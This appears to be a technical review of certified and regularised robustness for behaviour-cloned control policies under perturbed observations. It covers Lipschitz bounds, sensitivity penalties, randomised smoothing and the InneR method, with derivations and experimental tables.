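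Take a stochastic policy first. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so Q̃ lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ). The average of such a quantity can change by at most R_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation between the two action distributions. If L is the policy's Lipschitz constant in total variation, that distance is at most Lε, and

loss of return ≤ R_max/(1 − γ)² · Lε.

The printed proof equates total variation with the sum of absolute differences, which is twice as large. The result still holds, because the expected value of a quantity between 0 and some maximum can change by at most that maximum times the total variation.

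For a deterministic policy, total variation between actions is useless, so the bound measures how far the action moves, again at most Lε. Suppose that moving the action by one unit changes the reward by at most L_r and the distribution of the next state by at most L_P in total variation. Then a misreading changes the immediate reward by at most L_r · Lε and the discounted future by at most γR_max/(1 − γ) · L_P · Lε. Hence

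loss of return ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · (L_r + γR_max L_P/(1 − γ)) · Lε.

The paper's theorem uses the local constant at s in place of L and says that the bound holds for all s. Taken literally, this would certify a loss of zero for any policy whose output is constant around a single state. The proof averages the local constant over visited states and then replaces the average with the maximum, so L has to be the largest local constant over all states. Wu and colleagues consider that maximum intractable to compute, so they use the global bound K.

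The certificate also bounds only the return that an attacked clone loses relative to the same clone without an attack. The total gap between the expert and the attacked clone includes the return lost through imperfect copying as well. Lowering K\* reduces the bound on the loss from the attack but can increase the loss from imperfect copying.

### What the conversion factors cost

K limits the change in each number that the network outputs, but the certificate requires a distance between actions or between probabilities. Wu and colleagues' conversion from one to the other makes the bound much looser.

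For a deterministic policy with m action components, they bound the Euclidean distance by m times the largest change in any component. The tight factor is √m, because the distance is the square root of a sum of m squares. The difference matters in the three simulated walking tasks they used to test the method. Hopper is a one-legged robot with 3 motors, Walker2D has two legs and 6 motors, and Humanoid has 17 motors. The table uses the tested values of K\* and ε and assumes that training met the target.

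| Task | K\* | ε | Bound with factor m | Bound with factor √m | Largest distance between two allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 0.03 | 4.50 | 2.60 | 3.46 |
| Walker2D | 30 | 0.03 | 5.40 | 2.20 | 4.90 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 0.03 | 2.55 | 0.62 | 3.30 |

With the paper's factor, the bounds for Hopper and Walker2D exceed the largest physically possible change of action. With √m, all three bounds are below that maximum, although Hopper's action may still change by up to 75% of it. For Humanoid, the limit is 19%.

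For a policy that picks from m actions, the network scores each action and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Wu and colleagues prove that the total variation is at most (m²/2)Kε. One factor of m comes from bounding every entry in softmax's matrix of derivatives by 1. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, shows that the distance between two softmax outputs is at most half the distance between their inputs, in any of the usual norms, which reduces the factor from m²/2 to m/4.

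A short calculation gives a tighter bound. If no score changes by more than δ, the worst case raises the scores of some actions by δ and lowers the rest by δ. When the first group has total probability p, it gains probability at a rate of 2p(1 − p) per unit of δ, which is at most ½. The total variation is therefore at most Kε/2 for any number of actions. For ten actions, the three factors are 50, 2.5 and 0.5.

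Wu and colleagues also treat policies that add Gaussian noise to a continuous action. Their constant for this case grows with the variance of the noise, but it should shrink, because more noise makes the action distributions overlap more for a given shift in the mean. The proof bounds total variation by the KL divergence, which fails when both are small, and multiplies by the variance where it should divide. The standard bound on total variation is the shift in the mean divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. They include the case only for completeness and did not test it.

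### How much the certificate promises

No policy can lose more than R_max/(1 − γ), since that is the largest possible return. The stochastic bound is smaller than this only if

Lε < 1 − γ.

With γ = 0.99, Lε must be below 0.01. Wu and colleagues ran tests on CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, with K\* = 10 and ε = 0.10. Their conversion factor for two actions is 2, which gives Lε = 2. Total variation can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative even for a single decision. The tighter factor gives Lε = 0.5, still 50 times too large. They don't state a discount factor for the certificate, but 0.5 is small enough only if γ is below 0.5. That corresponds to a task of about two steps, while CartPole lasts up to 500.

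A different argument avoids the absurdity of a bound larger than the maximum. If the attacked and undisturbed policies choose the same action with probability at least 1 − τ at each step, two runs can be paired so that they remain identical through t decisions with probability at least (1 − τ)ᵗ. This bounds the loss by

R_max · τ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γτ)).

For τ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a policy with the maximum return of 100 is guaranteed to keep a return of at least 1. This guarantee is technically informative but useless in practice. The weakness isn't just an artefact of the derivation, because a total variation of 0.5 per step allows the adversary to change about half of all decisions.

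A useful certificate, say one that guarantees a loss of at most 10% of the maximum at ε = 0.10, requires K to be 0.02. A policy with that K can hardly balance the pole, because tipping the pole from one failing angle to the other (about 0.42 radians) with nothing else changing would change the probability of pushing right by less than half a percentage point.

The deterministic bound is no better for Hopper. Even with the factor √m and no reward term, it is informative at γ = 0.99 only if L_P is below 0.0039. Reversing every motor from full forward to full backward could then change the distribution of the next state by at most 0.013 in total variation, so the robot's actions would have almost no effect.

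### Simulators without randomness

A more basic problem with L_P is that it makes the deterministic certificate infinite in Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid. These tasks run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which each state and action lead to exactly one next state. Two slightly different actions normally lead to slightly different next states, and the total variation between two distinct certain outcomes is 1, however close they are. If the actions are 0.001 apart, L_P must be at least 1,000, and this lower bound grows without limit as the actions get closer. Wu and colleagues reject total variation as a distance between deterministic actions for the same reason, but keep it for the transitions. CartPole's dynamics are also deterministic, but its policy is stochastic, and the proof for stochastic policies doesn't use L_P.

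Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, avoid the problem by measuring both actions and transitions with the Wasserstein distance. For a deterministic simulator, this is the ordinary distance between next states, so L_P is finite whenever the physics is smooth. They use it to bound the gap between an expert and its clone:

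expert's return − clone's return ≤ L_Q/(1 − γ) · E over s from d_E of W(π(s), π_E(s)),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two choices of action and L_Q is the Lipschitz constant of the clone's Q-function, its expected return as a function of the current state and action.

The same argument gives a certificate against false readings, with one change. Wu and colleagues apply the lemma with the attacked policy's Q-function. That function need not be smooth, because the adversary can jump from one false reading to another. The lemma also holds with the two policies exchanged, which brings in the Q-function of the undisturbed policy and gives

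loss of return ≤ L_Q/(1 − γ) · Lε.

For L_Q, Maran and colleagues use a result by Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010). Moving the state by 1 unit moves the action by up to L, and so moves the next state by up to L_P(1 + L). The following states can move by further powers of the same factor, while discounting multiplies each step by γ. The series converges if

γL_P(1 + L) < 1, and then L_Q ≤ L_r / (1 − γL_P(1 + L)).

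Maran and colleagues call this condition very demanding. In the lane example, L_P = 1 and the expert policy −0.5s has L = 0.5. With γ = 0.99 the product is 1.485, so the condition fails even though the policy halves every offset. The policy's constant would have to be below 0.0101 to meet it. The formula adds the effects of the offset and the steering, but they have opposite signs and partly cancel.

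Knowledge of the system gives a much better answer. If the lane reward is 1 − |s| instead of all-or-nothing, then L_r = 1. The closed-loop analysis showed that misreadings of up to 0.1 metres can add at most 0.1 metres of offset in the long run, so the discounted loss is just under 10 out of 100. The general bound cannot give this number because it uses only the size of each effect.

The bound can fail without this condition. Maran and colleagues give an example with a single available action, where the next state is 1.15s, clipped to [−1, 1], and the reward is s. With γ = 0.75, the return has slope 7.27 at s = 0, matching the formula. With γ = 0.9, the product 0.9 × 1.15 is 1.035 and the slope at 0 is infinite. They also prove that no finite multiple of the Wasserstein distance bounds the loss in general, even when the environment and both policies are Lipschitz.

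A weaker form of smoothness always holds, provided the sets of states and actions have finite size. A function is Hölder continuous with exponent α if its output changes by at most a constant times the input change to the power α. Maran and colleagues prove that the Q-function has this property for every α below

min{1, −log γ / log(L_P(1 + L))},

and that the gap between expert and clone is at most a constant times the average of Wᵅ. No general bound of this form can have a larger exponent. In their example with γ = 0.9, the formula gives 0.75 (the paper prints 0.72). In the lane example it gives 0.025. With an exponent that small, halving the bound takes a more than trillionfold reduction in the error. As a certificate for readings off by 0.1 metres, the bound is at least 30,000 for every permitted α, when the most the car can lose is 100.

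*CMR* (2026), a method for humanoid walking on rough ground, gives a related bound on the return lost to noisy readings. The bound can grow exponentially with the length of the task, but a slip in the proof understates the growth. The action initially depends on both the misreading and the accumulated drift, but the proof omits the drift's effect on the action when computing the next state. With that term restored, the growth factor per step is L_f(1 + M) instead of L_f, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and M bounds the policy Jacobian. The same factor appears in the condition above.

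### Smoothing the problem with noise

Maran and colleagues also show that random noise on the actions can replace assumptions about the environment. Suppose the expert's action receives independent noise before it takes effect, and the clone's action does too. A small difference between the intended actions then only shifts two broad distributions that largely overlap. If Q_max bounds the absolute value of the clone's Q-function, the gap between the noisy expert and the noisy clone is at most

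2L_ℓ Q_max/(1 − γ) · E over s of W(π(s), π_E(s)),

where s comes from the noisy expert's states. The constant L_ℓ describes how fast the noise distribution changes when it shifts, and equals 1/(2σ) for Gaussian noise. The bound is linear in the copying error and requires no smoothness of the dynamics or the policies.

The guarantee applies to noisy policies, so it is useful only if noise does little harm to performance. In 2022 Maran and colleagues added noise to expert policies, though not to clones, in three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. Each task had three experts, trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms. For at least seven of the nine experts, performance did not drop significantly at noise levels up to about 0.3. Maran and colleagues attribute this to the noise averaging out over a run.

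Noise removes the problem of deterministic dynamics, but the bound again contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², because Q_max can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ). With nonnegative rewards, the argument gives a certificate only if Lε/(2σ) < 1 − γ. For the lane policy −0.5s and readings off by 0.1 metres, σ would have to exceed 2.5 metres, but the car must stay within 1 metre of the lane's centre.

### The experiment

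Wu and colleagues published their results in June 2025. They used reinforcement learning to train an expert for each of the four tasks, then recorded 100 trajectories from each expert, using 70% for training and 30% for validation. The experts and clones were deterministic in the three walking tasks and stochastic in CartPole. The walking policies had two hidden layers of 512 units each, and the CartPole policy had one hidden layer of 64 units. Wu and colleagues trained each method from four random seeds for 500,000 steps.

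Wu and colleagues compared their network with ordinary cloning and with SR²L, which penalises the largest change in action that a nearby reading can cause. They tested each policy with random noise and with two learned attacks. One is a network trained to change the policy's action as much as possible. The other, Robust Sarsa, learns to estimate future return and picks the misreading that reduces it most. They trained each attack four times and ran 75 episodes against each version.

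The table gives the average return with its standard deviation over 300 episodes. "Worst" refers to the most damaging of the three kinds of noise, at ε = 0.03 for the walking tasks and 0.10 for CartPole.

| Task | Ordinary, no noise | Lipschitz, no noise | Ordinary, worst | SR²L, worst | Lipschitz, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3340 ± 81 | 3330 ± 122 | 889 ± 496 | 873 ± 462 | 1094 ± 510 |
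| Walker2D | 4378 ± 11 | 4370 ± 148 | 1394 ± 1551 | 1379 ± 1606 | 2268 ± 1689 |
| Humanoid | 5399 ± 637 | 5313 ± 1409 | 2348 ± 1317 | 2430 ± 955 | 3548 ± 1023 |
| CartPole | 483 ± 35 | 473 ± 43 | 186 ± 7 | 177 ± 25 | 207 ± 14 |

The Lipschitz network had the best worst-case return in every task, with gains of 23% in Hopper, 63% in Walker2D, 51% in Humanoid and 11% in CartPole. The policies were still fragile, since Hopper lost two thirds of its return even with the Lipschitz network. Without noise, the network lost at most about 2% of its return.

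On CartPole, the benefit of the Lipschitz network depended strongly on the attack. The network raised the return from 195 to 301 against the attack that maximises the change of action, but only from 186 to 207 against Robust Sarsa. This makes sense because limiting how much the action changes doesn't make the remaining changes less harmful, and a well-timed attack can be effective even with small changes.

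The standard deviations are large, particularly in Walker2D, where the ordinary policy's standard deviation exceeds its mean. Some runs probably survived the attack while others ended in an early fall. The gain of 205 in Hopper would be about five standard errors if the 300 episodes were independent, but episodes that share a trained policy or a trained attack aren't independent, and four training seeds are few. The effect has the same direction in all four tasks, which is better evidence than its precise size in any one.

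Wu and colleagues evaluated each policy every 1,000 training steps and kept the checkpoint with the best score, explaining that cloning itself ignores rewards. This implies test runs in the simulator with access to the reward, which behaviour cloning by definition lacks, so someone with only recordings couldn't repeat the procedure. Choosing among 500 checkpoints also makes the noise-free results somewhat optimistic, though it doesn't obviously favour the Lipschitz network, since they did this for all methods. They also had to choose the target K\*, which ranged from 5 in Humanoid to 50 in Hopper. They found that setting it too high gives ordinary cloning, while setting it too low hurts performance without noise.

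None of this robustness is certified, since a stronger attack might do more damage than these three. In CartPole, the certificate at γ = 0.99 can't rule out losing nearly all the return, while the tested attacks removed a little over half. There is no certificate for the walking tasks. The penalty on K seems to work as a regulariser, and the certificate gives a reason why a smaller K should help but no estimate of how much.

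### Tighter layers and certificates from noise

A tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant would allow a more expressive policy under the same limit. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared several kinds of layer for policies that learn from rewards. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the most it can stretch an input. The layers rarely all stretch the same input by their maximum, so the network's true Lipschitz constant can be far below the limit. The newer Sandwich layer accounts for the activation function and lets individual layers have Lipschitz constants above 1 while keeping the whole network within the limit.

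Performance depended heavily on the choice of layer. In the video game Pong, spectral normalisation never produced a winning policy with a Lipschitz limit of 20 or less. On a pendulum task, a policy built from Sandwich layers with a limit of 4 scored −157, against −153 for an unconstrained policy. Under an attack of size 0.11, the Sandwich policy kept the pendulum upright, while the unconstrained one let it fall. Barbara and colleagues also searched for pairs of inputs with the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. This search gives a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, and comparing it with the upper limit shows how much slack a design has.

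Lipschitz networks have since improved mostly in image classification. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) obtains tighter global bounds by semidefinite optimisation, and splits the problem into smaller ones to scale to larger networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains networks with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which increases certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs and notes that computing a certificate takes a single pass through the network.

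That pass is enough for a classifier, because the certificate concerns one decision. A policy makes hundreds of decisions, and converting to return multiplies the uncertainty in each by up to 1/(1 − γ)². Even if the CartPole network's true Lipschitz constant were 1 instead of 10, an exact bound would give Lε = 0.05, which is five times too large at γ = 0.99. Better layers can help a policy perform well under a Lipschitz limit, but they cannot by themselves make this certificate useful.

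Large cloned policies are even further from a useful certificate. *STEP* (2026) computed the layer-by-layer bound for a diffusion policy, which generates an action by repeatedly removing noise, and found the bound large and conservative. Estimates from the gradients at actual inputs were smaller, but they can't certify the policy because a certificate also has to cover the inputs that weren't tested.

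Randomised smoothing obtains a certificate differently, by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every reading before it reaches the policy. A small misreading shifts the distribution of noisy readings only slightly, so the probability of any outcome of the run can't change much. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes how to use the returns of many noisy runs to derive a lower bound on the expected return under attack. Because the bound applies to the whole run, it doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics.

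*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) gives a formula for the size of attack that such a certificate covers. Let p be a statistical lower bound on the probability of success without an attack, and q the probability that one wants to guarantee. The certified budget is

B = σ/√κ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the corresponding point on the standard normal curve and κ weights the squared perturbations. B limits the square root of the sum of squared misreadings over the entire run. With κ = 1, p = 0.99 and q = 0.9, it is about 1.04σ.

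An observation error of fixed size ε at each of T steps requires a budget of ε√T, which grows far more slowly with T than the T² term in the Lipschitz certificate. But 500 steps of CartPole at ε = 0.10 still require a budget of 2.24, which means σ must be about 2.1. An episode ends when the pole tilts by about 0.21 radians, so the noise would be ten times larger than the angle the policy depends on, and no policy could succeed 99% of the time.

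Smoothing certifies only the policy that receives the noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing its policies with σ = 0.10 cut their success rate without attacks to about 65%. The paper therefore reports the certificate as a check on the trained policy's smoothness and deploys the unsmoothed policy, to which the certificate does not apply.

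## Penalties on local sensitivity, and a 2026 test of them

A Lipschitz limit on a whole network is so restrictive partly because it also covers inputs that the policy will never meet. A less restrictive approach is to penalise the policy's sensitivity at the training states. The training loss then includes the difference between the policy's output at a recorded state and its output at a nearby perturbed state.

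### Searching for the worst nearby state

For a cloned policy, the training problem becomes

minimise over π: E over s from d_D of [ℓ(π(s), π_E(s)) + λ · max over s′ in B_ε(s) of D(π(s), π(s′))],

where D measures the difference between two outputs and λ is the weight of the penalty. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbed state that changes the output most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the policy so that even this change is small.

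Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, introduced SR²L, a baseline in the tests of the global Lipschitz network. For deterministic policies, D is the squared distance between the actions at the original and perturbed states. For stochastic policies, it is the Jeffreys divergence, which averages the KL divergences in the two directions. For each state s in a batch, the algorithm starts at a random point near s and takes ten gradient steps of size 0.2ε to increase D. If a step leaves B_ε(s), the algorithm moves back to the nearest point inside it. It then updates the policy with the perturbed state held fixed. Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to learn from less data. They reasoned that physical systems change smoothly from state to state, so good policies should too.

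Zhang and colleagues arrived at almost the same penalty from a bound on the return. If R_max is the largest absolute reward and TV is the largest total variation between π(·|s) and π(·|s′), over all s and all s′ in B_ε(s), then

loss of return ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · TV.

With γ = 0.99 and nonnegative rewards, the bound is informative only when TV is below about 0.005. Like the certificate for the global Lipschitz network, it is too weak to be practical, but it gives a reason to keep TV small.

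Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues use the KL divergence instead, relying on the inequality TV ≤ √(KL/2). For a Gaussian policy with mean μ(s) and fixed covariance Σ, the penalty at s is the largest value over B_ε(s) of

½ (μ(s′) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s′) − μ(s)).

The bound needs the worst case over all states, but the penalty adds up the values at the states in the sampled trajectories. For a deterministic policy, the penalty uses the distance between the two actions, because adding Gaussian noise to the actions would make the total variation roughly proportional to that distance.

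The inner search can't use ordinary gradient ascent starting from s′ = s, because the penalty is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is also zero. One remedy is to add random noise to the gradient steps. This may miss the worst perturbation, so it gives a lower bound on the maximum penalty. Another remedy, convex relaxation, replaces each activation function with a convex region that contains it. This gives an upper bound, so minimising it also limits the true maximum.

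In 2020 Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes. The last three columns show the lowest result from five attacks.

| Task | ε | PPO, no attack | PPO, attacked | With penalty (noisy search), attacked | With penalty (convex relaxation), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
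| Hopper | 0.075 | 3168 | 734 | 1403 | 1224 |
| Walker2D | 0.05 | 4620 | 914 | 2468 | 2076 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5271 | 884 | 6074 | 4690 |

The penalised policies kept far more of their return under attack, and in Humanoid they also scored higher without one. Training on attacked states without the penalty did badly. In Hopper, for example, its return was 174 or less even without an attack. The noisy search beat convex relaxation in all three tasks despite its weaker guarantee, possibly because convex relaxation's upper bound is loose and makes the penalty too strong.

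A perturbation that changes the action a lot is not necessarily the one that reduces the return most. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore trains an adversary to minimise the return, and alternates this with training the policy.

The gains hardly carried over to cloning. In the 2025 tests by Wu and colleagues, SR²L did about as badly under attack as ordinary cloning. This may be because a reinforcement learner can find a different way of walking that tolerates misreadings, while a clone has to copy the expert's walk. Differences in tuning could also explain it.

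*On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness for Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation* (2021) applies local smoothness to generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner's reward depends on the discriminator's output. The paper promotes local Lipschitzness in both the policy and the discriminator, and argues from theory and experiments that a smooth discriminator makes the learned policy more robust. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had already found that a version of the method that reuses old data works well only if the learned reward is locally Lipschitz. Behaviour cloning has no learned reward, so only the penalty on the policy carries over.

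### Why a small penalty is not a certificate

Suppose we have only two recordings of the lane-keeping expert −0.5s, at 0 and 0.5 metres, with actions 0 and −0.25. The budget is ε = 0.1 metres and D is the squared distance. A clone that doesn't steer below 0.25 metres and steers by −0.25 from there on copies both recordings perfectly. Its action is also constant within 0.1 metres of each recording, so its penalty is zero. The expert's policy has a penalty of (0.5 × 0.1)² = 0.0025 at each recording, so the clone has a lower training loss than the expert. But when the car is at 0.2 metres, an adversary can report 0.3 and change the clone's action by 0.25, five times as much as it could change the expert's.

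A neural network would probably be smoother than a staircase, but the penalty does not require this. If the recordings were 0.05 metres apart, the checked neighbourhoods would overlap, which would rule out the large jump. In higher dimensions, such coverage takes an enormous number of recordings, as it did for the guarantee of Al Makdah and colleagues. Even with full coverage, the average penalty can be low when a few states are very sensitive, and a gradient search can miss the worst perturbation at any of them.

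Convex relaxation removes the last of these problems. It can prove how far the action can change at a given state, and for a policy with discrete actions it can sometimes prove that the action can't change at all. Zhang and colleagues proved this for every decision in their tested runs of the video game Pong, so no attack within the budget could have changed the score in those runs. The guarantee covers only the starting conditions they tested. If n decisions lack a proof and each has m possible actions under attack, finding the worst outcome requires simulating mⁿ runs (the paper prints nᵐ), which is about a million for m = 2 and n = 20. Zhang and colleagues leave certificates on the return for continuous actions to future work, because a bound on the action barely constrains the reward when the dynamics are complex.

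### How an f-divergence becomes a limit on the Jacobian

The KL, Jeffreys and total variation penalties are f-divergences between two distributions over actions. For small perturbations, they limit the policy Jacobian, as a Lipschitz penalty does.

Let d be a small change in the state, and let u be the ratio π(a|s + d)/π(a|s) for some action a. If g(a, s) is the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to s, then u is about 1 + gᵀd. The f-divergence is the average of f(u) over actions drawn from π(·|s), and near u = 1

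f(u) ≈ f(1) + f′(1)(u − 1) + ½ f″(1)(u − 1)².

The first term is zero by definition. The second averages to zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. What remains is

D_f(π(·|s + d) ‖ π(·|s)) ≈ ½ f″(1) · dᵀF(s)d, where F(s) = E over a from π(·|s) of g(a, s)g(a, s)ᵀ.

F(s) is the Fisher information of the action distribution with respect to the state. (In machine learning, the term more often refers to derivatives with respect to the network's weights.) For small perturbations, the choice of f changes only the constant f″(1), which λ can absorb. The KL and Jeffreys divergences have the same constant, 1. Total variation is an exception because its f has a kink at u = 1, so the divergence grows in proportion to the length of d instead of its square.

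If d can point in any direction and has length at most ε, the worst case is ½ f″(1)ε² times the largest eigenvalue of F(s). For a Gaussian policy with fixed covariance, g = JᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ(s)), where J is the Jacobian of the mean action, and averaging gives

F = JᵀΣ⁻¹J.

The penalty therefore limits the Jacobian, weighting each component of the action by how precisely the policy controls it. If steering has a standard deviation of 0.1 and speed one of 0.02, a change of 0.01 in speed counts as much as a change of 0.05 in steering.

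In two dimensions, suppose the car measures its own offset x and the irrelevant position w of a roadside sign. A clone has learned the mean action −0.5x + 0.1w, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then J = (−0.5, 0.1), and F has rows (25, −5) and (−5, 1), with eigenvalues 26 and 0. The table shows the effect of perturbations of length 0.1 metres.

| Change in (x, w), metres | Change in mean action | KL divergence |
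|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | −0.05 | 0.125 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| (−0.098, 0.020), the worst direction | 0.051 | 0.130 |
| (0.020, 0.098), the ignored direction | 0 | 0 |

The worst direction is almost entirely a change in offset, so the penalty mostly reduces the response to the offset, which the car needs to stay in its lane, and has little effect on the response to the sign.

Shen and colleagues also propose an f-divergence on the states themselves but do not test it. Their formula takes the largest average of D(π(s), π(s′)) when s comes from the true state distribution and s′ from any distribution close to it, as measured by an f-divergence or a Wasserstein distance. If s and s′ are separate random draws, as the formula suggests, the formula compares actions at unrelated states and is zero only for a policy that always does the same thing. Pairing each state with its own misreading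 would avoid this problem. An f-divergence does not provide such a pairing, whereas the Wasserstein distance does, because it specifies where each bit of probability moves.

### Shrinking useful responses

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) objects that penalties of this kind make a policy less sensitive to everything. A robot should ignore a banana moved across the table but respond when its target moves. The paper compares plain cloning with two common Jacobian penalties, neither of which needs an inner search.

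The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of the Jacobian's entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. The singular values are the factors by which the Jacobian stretches changes in perpendicular directions. Penalising this norm is like penalising the average squared change in action under small perturbations in random directions, whereas SR²L uses the worst direction. The nuclear norm is the sum of the unsquared singular values. If the singular values are 2 and 0.1, the gradient of the squared Frobenius norm is 20 times as large for the first as for the second, while the gradient of the nuclear norm is the same for both and can drive the smaller one to zero. A policy whose Jacobian loses a singular value can no longer adjust all components of its action independently.

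The example with the sign shows why the Frobenius penalty doesn't separate useful inputs from useless ones. Suppose x and w are independent in the recordings and uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3 metres, so each has a variance of 0.03. If plain cloning gives the slopes (−0.5, 0.1), adding 0.01 times the squared Frobenius norm multiplies both by 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75, giving (−0.375, 0.075). The car reacts less to the sign, but it also corrects its offset less, and the ratio between the two responses is still 5 to 1.

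### Aligning what the policy ignores

Christie and colleagues' own method, InneR, tries to make a policy insensitive to the same small changes at nearby states. When there are more state variables than action components, the policy's Jacobian always has a null space, the set of directions that it maps to zero, so small changes in those directions leave the action unchanged. In the example, the action stays the same when the offset changes if the sign moves five times as far in the same direction. This insensitivity is useless, and its direction may be different at another state.

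For n state variables and m action components, the method first forms the matrix A(s) = JᵀMJ at each state, where M weights the components of the action and is normally the identity. It then averages A over a group of states. The averaged matrix maps a direction to zero only if every state in the group ignores that direction. If all of them ignore the same n − m directions, the n − m smallest eigenvalues of the average are zero. InneR penalises the share

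(sum of the n − m smallest eigenvalues) / (sum of all eigenvalues).

Suppose the clone has the Jacobian (−0.5, 0.1) at one state and (−0.5, −0.1) at another. Each A has a zero eigenvalue, but their average is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.25 and 0.01, so the penalty is 0.01/0.26, or 3.8%. The smaller eigenvalue corresponds to the direction of the sign, so reducing it removes the clone's response to the sign and leaves the slope of −0.5 unchanged. Dividing by the sum of the eigenvalues also matters, because otherwise shrinking every Jacobian would reduce the penalty.

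If the Jacobian were (−0.5, 0.1) at both states, the penalty would be zero even though the policy would still react to the sign. InneR requires only that the policy be insensitive to the same directions at each state, so the policy has to learn from the training data which directions matter.

The parts of the state that matter can also change during a task. A robot stacking two blocks can ignore the lower block until it has picked up the upper one. InneR therefore allows different states to have different null spaces. For each state in a training batch, it finds the states where the policy already responds to the most similar directions, usually eight including the state itself, and averages over that group. It forms new groups at every training step. Christie and colleagues also tested a version without groups, InneR-C, which averages over the whole batch.

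For stochastic policies, F(s) replaces A(s). A diffusion policy has no simple formula for the probability of an action, so the method estimates the gradients in F from the policy's denoising loss, which is the network's error in predicting the noise added to an action. The method needs second derivatives and many matrix decompositions. With a 16-dimensional state, it made training 6.5 times slower for an ordinary network and 5 times slower for a diffusion policy.

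### The simulated comparisons

Christie and colleagues ran two sets of simulations, each with ten random seeds. In the first, a point in four-dimensional space has 40 steps to reach a goal. The 16 state variables are the point's position, the goal's position and eight irrelevant numbers. A harder version has two goals, and the sign of the last state variable determines which one the point should reach. The error is the final distance from the goal, averaged over 1,000 starts. The point typically starts about 16 units from the goal.

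With 100 demonstrations and a single goal, increasing the number of state variables from 8 to 32 raised the error of plain cloning from 0.5 to 7.4 and that of InneR from 0.2 to 0.9. Both norm penalties did worse than plain cloning at every state size. With 16 state variables, an ordinary network needed 100 demonstrations to bring the error below one unit with InneR and 400 with plain cloning. A diffusion policy needed 50 with InneR and 100 with plain cloning. InneR-C did as well as InneR with one goal but failed with two, as expected if the relevant variables change between groups of states.

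The second set of simulations used a small quadrotor, which had to fly to a target, land within 5 centimetres of it and stay still. Its state contained 19 useful variables, and up to three other drones each added seven irrelevant ones. When InneR was used to train an ordinary network on 500 demonstrations, the quadrotor landed successfully in 97% of cases without other drones and 77% with three. With this network, InneR did better than plain cloning throughout. With a diffusion policy and three other drones, plain cloning did slightly better, at 82% against 81%.

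Two further tests made the irrelevant information harder to ignore. In one, the irrelevant variables had a correlation of 0.9 with the goal's position during training and none during testing, so a policy that had learned to rely on them would fail. In the other, an invertible non-linear function mixed the state variables, so every number the policy received contained both relevant and irrelevant information. The point-mass results are for the version with two goals.

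| Task and measure | Policy | Test | Plain cloning | InneR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, final error | Ordinary network | False shortcut | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| | Diffusion | False shortcut | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| | Ordinary network | Mixed variables | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| | Diffusion | Mixed variables | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Drone, successful landings | Ordinary network | False shortcut | 77.0% | 88.4% |
| | Diffusion | False shortcut | 59.4% | 76.6% |
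| | Ordinary network | Mixed variables | 76.8% | 86.4% |
| | Diffusion | Mixed variables | 68.4% | 69.1% |

The results with mixed variables are especially useful because there are no irrelevant variables to delete. In the other tests, an engineer who knew which variables were irrelevant could simply delete them.

The norm penalties did worse than plain cloning in all of these tests. With mixed variables and an ordinary network, the drone landed in 7.5% of cases with the Frobenius penalty and 5.2% with the nuclear penalty. Measurements in the point-mass task suggest this may be because both penalties increased the share of the Jacobian that InneR penalises, so what the policy ignored varied more from state to state. They did this even though they made the Jacobian much smaller. InneR reduced this share and kept the Jacobian at least as large as under plain cloning.

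These comparisons probably make the norm penalties look worse than they are. As the weight of either penalty goes to zero, training reduces to plain cloning, so a policy that does much worse than plain cloning has too large a weight for its task. In the point-mass task, Christie and colleagues tried weights over several orders of magnitude and found that larger ones always increased the error, which suggests that the best weight there was close to zero. For the drone, they reduced InneR's weight from 0.2 or 0.3 to 0.01 but gave the norm penalties the same weights as in the point-mass task. The landing rates of 5% to 8% may therefore reflect poor tuning. Norm penalties do seem to offer little help against irrelevant variables, but the simulations don't establish how much harm a well-tuned one would do.

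### The robot arm

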